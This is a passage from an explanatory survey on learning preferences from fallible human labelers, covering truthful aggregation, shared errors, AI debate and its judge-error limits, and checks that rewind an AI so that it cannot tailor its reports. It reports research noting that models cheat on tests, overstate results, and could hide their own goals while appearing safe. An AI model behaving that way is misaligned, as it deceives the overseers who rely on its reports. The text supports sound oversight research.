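Under squared error, labelers minimize their expected error by reporting what they believe. Suppose a labeler believes there is a 70% chance that the first response is better. Reporting 70% gives an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while reporting 100% raises it to 0.30. The rule for updating labelers' weights also matters. Hedge, a popular rule that shrinks weights exponentially with the error, gives confident labelers a reason to exaggerate.

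With m labelers and T rounds, the system's total squared error exceeds that of the best single labeler by at most 3√(T·ln(m)/2), so the average excess per round approaches zero as T grows. With equal weights, the average excess may never approach zero, because inaccurate labelers keep their influence. The median has the same problem, because it gives no extra weight to one labeler who is always right when most of the others are wrong. This is not a problem when labelers simply have different tastes, as the colleagues do, and none is more right than another.

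The guarantee takes a long time to become useful. For five labelers and 100 rounds, or about two years of weekly updates, the permitted excess is 0.27 per round. This is more than the squared error of a system that ignores every labeler and always reports 50%, which is 0.25. After 10,000 rounds, the permitted excess is 0.027. In a simulation with five labelers and 100 rounds, the weights came to reflect each labeler's accuracy, but Hao and Duan generated both the preferences and the correct answers at random.

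Their later paper, *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026), extends the method to rounds in which only one labeler responds. It also shows how a more accurate newcomer can overtake an established labeler. With five labelers, a newcomer whose squared error is lower by 0.1 takes at most about 1,900 of 10,000 rounds to overtake an established labeler who starts with ten times the weight.

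The 2026 paper applies the method to factual questions whose answers can be checked later. For example, pavement sensors can show whether a road was congested. Most preference comparisons can't be checked this way. Labelers' answers can be compared with customers' choices instead, but the system then rewards labelers for predicting what the typical customer would choose rather than reporting their own preferences.

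The proof of honesty also depends on what labelers want. Hao and Duan measure a labeler's influence by the sum of their weights over all rounds, although a labeler's effect on the average depends on their share of the total weight. Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that people usually care about what the final model does. A labeler with that aim could answer honestly for months to build up weight, then lie in the one round that mattered to them.

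## What can be learned when labelers share the same error?

The methods so far work only when some answers are right where others are wrong. If honest labelers all make the same mistake, their answers agree, so comparing them does not reveal the mistake. Paying labelers to be truthful does not help either, because they already report what they believe.

### More answers, same mistake

Suppose the household robot's manufacturer asks online workers which of two clips shows the robot holding a glass securely, and the camera angle misleads 60% of viewers. The majority vote of five workers is wrong 68% of the time, and that of 101 workers is wrong 98% of the time. Asking the same workers again does not help, because they see the same clips.

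Weaker connections between people's errors also limit what a crowd can do. Suppose m workers each give a numerical rating, and the errors of any two workers have a correlation of ρ. Averaging their ratings is then only as accurate as averaging

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.1, a thousand workers are worth about ten, and adding more never gets past ten. Copies of one AI model that all make the same errors have a correlation of 1, so a thousand of them are worth a single labeler.

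Persistent errors, which a labeler repeats when asked the same question again, do less harm on their own. The seven questions of the Hamming code are all different, so the code corrects one false answer whether or not the labeler would repeat it. A persistent error can't be corrected when only one question distinguishes two goals, as with neighboring speed settings, and for a similar reason it can make groupings impossible to learn. But an error that affects every question on a topic can produce more false answers than any plausible lie budget allows.

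### Reversed answers

The extreme case is a labeler who always answers in reverse. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this labeler prefers A to B with probability

σ(−(r(A) − r(B))) = σ((−r(A)) − (−r(B))).

The right-hand side describes an honest labeler whose rewards are −r. The two labelers have the same probability of giving each answer, so collecting more comparisons cannot help distinguish them.

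One comparison with a known answer would settle this case. If the manufacturer is sure that nobody wants broken glasses, an owner who chooses the clip with broken glasses must be answering in reverse. But an owner might also reverse only the answers about some preferences, such as noise. If the owner could reverse the answers about any combination of the ten preferences, any set of answers is consistent with all 1,024 goals. The robot would then need a known answer about each preference, and those answers would already give it the whole goal.

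Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Their learner sees only a person's behavior, which includes answers to questions. From this it has to work out both the person's reward function and their *planner*, which turns the reward function into behavior and includes all the person's biases.

Every possible reward function is consistent with whatever the person does, because any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the observed behavior. This is true even if the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation cannot help.

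If the evidence fits both a reward R and its opposite, −R, then any policy the robot picks has at least half of the largest possible regret under one of them. Suppose the total reward under R ranges from −10 to 10 across the robot's possible policies, and the robot picks a policy that earns 4. Its regret is 6 if the true reward is R. If the true reward is −R, the same policy earns −4 and its regret is 14. For any policy, the two regrets add up to 20, the gap between the best and worst policies, so at least one of them is 10 or more.

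### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea by measuring the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward together. Three absurd pairs come out among the shortest:

- a planner that always produces the observed behavior, with a reward of zero for everything;
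- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else.

Each of these planner-reward pairs adds only a few instructions to a description of the behavior. Running the planner on the reward reproduces the behavior, so no pair that fits the behavior can be much shorter than that description.

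If the true reward is reversed and the planner reverses it back before using it, the new planner and reward also produce the same behavior as the true pair. The program grows by a few instructions at most, so simplicity gives almost no reason to prefer what a person wants over its exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any realistic account of a person is much more complex than the absurd pairs. It would have to specify, for instance, how much an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate, and why the shift is smaller for wine. This is the weaker part of their case, because human behavior is itself very complicated, and a long, realistic account could still be the shortest way to generate it. The argument about the reversed twin does not depend on this conjecture.

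They conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about people's wants or errors that cannot be learned from observation. People seem to share some of these, since they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally. A lie budget is one such assumption, but researchers have proposed others that suit shared errors better.

### Errors only between nearly equal options

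Labelers may be unreliable only when two options are close in value. *Sorting and Selection with Imprecise Comparisons* (Ajtai, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) assumes that a comparison is correct if the values differ by more than a threshold δ, and otherwise may be right or wrong. The idea comes from psychology, where the *just noticeable difference* is the smallest difference between two stimuli that people can reliably detect. The model allows any number of these errors, including ones that all labelers share.

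Small errors can still add up. Suppose a list of ten options runs from worst to best in steps of exactly δ, and a robot has to put the best one first. Bubble sort compares neighbors and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Every comparison is between options δ apart, so every answer may be false and the list may never change. In that case, the option the robot puts first is 9δ worse than the best.

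Comparing every pair and ranking the options by their number of wins is much safer. Suppose X is better than Y by more than 2δ. Anything that Y beats is at most δ better than Y, so it is more than δ worse than X, and X beats it too. X also beats Y, so X has more wins than Y. The top-ranked option is therefore at most 2δ worse than the best one.

An example with three options shows that this guarantee cannot be improved. Let A, B and C be worth 0, 1 and 2, and let δ be 1. Labelers say that A beats B and B beats C, which are both permitted errors, and correctly say that C beats A. Each option has one win, so the answers do not reveal which is best, and a robot with a fixed rule may choose A. Acharya, Falahatgar and colleagues (2016) show in *Maximum Selection and Sorting with Adversarial Comparators* that any method, even a randomized one, still picks the option worth 0 a third of the time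 in the worst arrangement.

With 1,024 options there are 523,776 pairs. Ajtai and colleagues give a cheaper method with the same 2δ guarantee:

1. Take any 32 of the remaining options, compare all pairs among them, and find the one with the most wins.
2. Compare this winner with every remaining option, and discard the options that lose.
3. Repeat until at most 32 options remain, then compare all pairs among those and choose the one with the most wins.

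If the best option is eliminated, it has lost to an option at most δ worse. That winner also beats every option more than 2δ worse than the best, so none of those options survives the round.

Acharya and colleagues reduce the number of comparisons much further for errors that are fixed in advance for each pair, as persistent errors are. Their method, which resembles the sorting algorithm quicksort, picks an option at random, compares it with all the others, and continues with those that win. An adversary who decides each answer during the search can make this method compare every pair. For that case, they have another method that needs a number of comparisons proportional to the number of options, if the questioner accepts a small chance of failure.

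| Method | Comparisons to find a good option among 1,024 | Comparisons to sort all 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Compare all pairs | 523,776 | 523,776 |
| Ajtai and colleagues, any errors within δ | 65,536 | 131,072 |
| Acharya and colleagues, errors fixed in advance | Under 2,048 on average | About 14,200 on average |

Comparing all pairs has the advantage of needing only one batch. *Sorting and Selection in Rounds with Adversarial Comparisons* (2023) studies how many comparisons a questioner needs when they can be split into a few batches.

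The threshold assumption suits biases of limited size. If labelers overrate or underrate each option by at most δ/2, perhaps because they like long answers, they can reverse only pairs that are within δ of each other. The assumption does not suit the case of the simulated robot hand that only seemed to grasp objects. There, δ would have to be as large as the difference between success and failure, so a learner could choose a failure and still satisfy the guarantee.

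### Errors on a small share of questions

People may instead be badly wrong about a few questions, without anyone knowing which ones. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, builds this possibility into AI debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge about a claim too complex for the judge to check alone. A full check would break the claim into far too many small questions for people to answer, so the debaters direct the judge to the few they dispute. If people are systematically wrong about those questions, the wrong side can win.

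Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a share ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ. In a debate, Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Bob chooses a set of questions that makes up at most ε of μ, and may replace the human answers to those questions with any others. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives every such set of errors.

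Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overwrite 100 answers. An argument that depends on a single answer fails, because Bob will overwrite it. If the argument depends on a majority of 300 answers, Alice needs at least 251 of them in her favor before Bob changes any. As in the liar game, she has to plan for the worst placement of the errors, but Bob's limit applies to all the questions that could come up, while a liar-game budget applies to the questions actually asked.

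Because Bob's set may be far too large to write down, the protocol saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate begins. Whenever a human answer comes up, the judge can ask Cliff whether Bob may overwrite it. The protocol restores Cliff to the saved state each time, so one decision cannot depend on another. To enforce the limit, it asks Cliff about random questions from μ and measures how often Cliff answers yes. Irving notes that Cliff would need to have worked out a great deal in advance, and that it is unclear how well the guarantee holds for debaters with limited computing power.

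The choice of μ matters as much as the size of ε. If μ describes the questions people normally face, human judges may well be right 99% of the time. But skilled debaters could steer toward strange questions, almost all from the 1% that judges get wrong, and the judges would then be wrong nearly every time. The alternative is to measure errors on the questions that trained debaters produce. Developers can observe these questions but have less reason to expect people to answer them well.

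In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could check ε by experiment when many of the questions have no known right answers. Irving replied with two partial remedies. Sometimes a team of experts with more time can give more accurate answers, and comparing these with the labelers' answers gives some evidence about ε. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful tasks, then lower it a little. The first remedy misses any error that the experts share with everyone else. The second finds the most protection that still lets the system make progress, which may be less than developers need.

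Wei Dai's other objection was that a tiny share of all questions may include every relevant one. He imagined a debate about whether a particular computer program will ever stop running, with ε measured over all possible programs. Bob could overwrite every answer relevant to this program and stay far below the limit. The same could happen to the household robot if questions about kitchen knives made up less than 1% of the total. Irving did not address this objection in his reply.

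### Measuring the share within one calculation

Later work avoids the problem of relevance by counting only the questions used in a particular calculation. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, call a calculation robust if changing a share ε of the human answers it uses would not change its result. This is a stricter requirement, because people must now be right about nearly all the questions that matter to that one result.

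Robustness lets a person check an AI's work with a small number of questions. Suppose an AI reports the result of a long calculation, along with the human answers it relied on. If the result is wrong, more than a share ε of those answers must be false. With ε at 1%, checking 300 answers at random finds a false one 95% of the time. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) makes such checks efficient by returning the AI to a saved state before each one, so that it cannot adjust what it reports based on earlier checks. In a test where an image classifier answered in place of the human, about 76 checks were typically enough for calculations with up to 67 million questions.

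These checks compare the AI's report with what people would say, which may not be the truth. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes proofs of this type as taking human judgments to be correct by definition. This does no harm if people are wrong about at most a share ε of the questions, because correcting those answers would not change the result. If they are wrong about more, the checks can confirm a false result. Chen and colleagues suggest making calculations more robust by rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer of several people. That would help with slips, but the workers who saw the glass from a misleading angle would still be wrong however the manufacturer worded the question.

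A debate can also penalize arguments that depend too heavily on a few judgments. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that is true if most published papers on a subject are sound and support it. If Alice says that two-thirds of the papers do, but in fact no more than half do, then at least a quarter of the papers she counts are unsound or don't support the claim. Bob therefore has at least a one in four chance of exposing her by checking one of them at random. If she says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single mistake would overturn her conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol lets Bob win by showing that her argument is this fragile.

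Each paper may depend on further claims. If the debate goes five levels deep and Bob has a one in four chance at each level, he finds the flaw in about one attempt in 1,024. A full search with 99 claims at every level would cover 9.5 billion. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it knows nothing about human judgments except the answers people give. The rule guards against a few misjudged papers, but if a third of the papers use the same flawed method and judges do not recognize the flaw, Alice can win with a false claim that looks safely supported.

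### When the bias has a known form

If a learner has an accurate model of how people make errors, it can often infer their preferences from their answers. If that model included the fact that the camera angle hid the robot's grip, the learner would not treat the workers' choices as evidence about the grip. It could then request a side view.

A wrong model of the bias can do more harm than the bias itself. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a simulated person who looks at most four steps ahead and walks to a small nearby reward because a larger one is farther away than that. A learner that assumes the person makes only random errors concludes that the two rewards are nearly equal. Across the paper's simulations, using the wrong model of the person reduced accuracy far more than switching from one known type of irrationality to another.

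*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines learners that are wrong about which options a person could choose. For example, a shopper may buy a product with flashy packaging because they had no way to judge a cheaper one on its merits. A robot that does not realize this will conclude that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the learner mistakes the person's choice for the worst one available and moves toward the opposite of the true reward. Some of these mistakes do much less damage than others, so a designer who is unsure which options the person had may be able to err toward the less harmful ones.

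No model of human error is exactly right, so it matters how much a small inaccuracy in the model can distort the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study this for learning from a person's actions, where the actions can vary continuously. For any dataset and any model the learner assumes, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. This person's behavior differs from the model only at the precise actions in the dataset. They consider this worst case too contrived to be likely in practice.

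Their positive result rules out such abrupt changes. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability to be a curve that bends downward, by at least a constant c, as the reward weights vary. The expected squared error in the weights is then at most

(2/c) × D,

where D is the average KL divergence between the person's true behavior and the model's predictions. Halving the model's inaccuracy therefore halves the bound.

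The constant 2/c can make the bound weak for comparisons. With a single reward weight and options that differ by one unit, the bend in the Bradley–Terry curve equals its slope, which is the quantity κ from the dueling-bandit bounds. If reward differences can reach 5, 2/c is about 300. Predicting that people choose an option 75% of the time when the true figure is 73% gives a D of about 0.001. If that is typical of the model's errors, the bound allows an error of about 0.55 in the weight, though the actual error may be much smaller.

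Hong and colleagues found no sudden failures in their experiments. They simulated people who were shortsighted, who underestimated the role of chance, or who were still learning the task. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and had the learner infer where each player was trying to land. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. The learner's estimate of the landing site improved steadily as its model of the players improved. But the researchers knew the right answer and could build the improved model from the players' own behavior. A developer trying to learn someone's private preferences has no known answer to test the model against.

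### What happens when people check an AI's answers

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can catch an AI's mistakes by doing their own research. They recruited 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave the probability that each of a question's two possible answers was right. They then saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that its answers were usually but not always correct, and gave new probabilities. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave their last estimate. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up.

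GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants with the suggestions were right 73% of the time and those without them 74%, so neither group did better than someone who always trusted GPT-4. Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose less when it was. Many who found no evidence against an answer took that as support for it. One wrote, about a wrong answer, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

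The suggestions may have failed partly because they were poor. Experts thought only 39% of GPT-4's suggestions for the twelve questions it got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer. Showing people arguments for both sides had no clear benefit either. In an earlier experiment with 192 people and an older model, the model alone was right 75% of the time, compared with 69% for people who could chat with it and 73% for people who also saw its arguments for each answer.

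In this study, 20 minutes of research strengthened some of the participants' errors instead of exposing them, although Irving suggests that more time and effort can reveal how often people are wrong. The participants were not specialists, however, and Recchia and colleagues caution that experts or stronger methods, such as a full debate, might do better. The study shows that one persuasive source can push many people toward the same mistake, but its questions had factual answers, so it does not measure how often this happens when people judge their own preferences.

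In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that errors of this kind could make a dangerous AI look safe. They imagine ten AI-written research papers that each give evidence that a new model is not secretly pursuing its own goals. Suppose each finding is four times as likely if the model is safe, and the reader starts with even odds. If the papers are independent, the chance that the model is unsafe falls to about one in a million. If they all rest on one assumption and amount to a single piece of evidence, the chance is still 20%. A reader who mistakenly treated the papers as independent could therefore be far too confident that the model is safe, even if every paper were correct about its own evidence.

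Papers by AI systems could share errors because the systems have the same training data and weights, because human reviewers have the same blind spots, or because everyone uses the same methods. Training a system to produce work people approve of adds to the problem, because the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. A reward model trained on people's comparisons could have the same problem. Bowkis and colleagues support their case with examples of current models cheating on tests and overstating their results, but they do not measure how strongly the errors are correlated.

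They propose studying tasks that specialists can grade reliably and other people cannot, as Recchia and colleagues did with law and surgery. Researchers could then measure how often non-specialists make the same mistake, and whether debate or another method makes this less common. A developer who used the measured rate to set ε would still have to assume that it applies to questions no specialist can grade.
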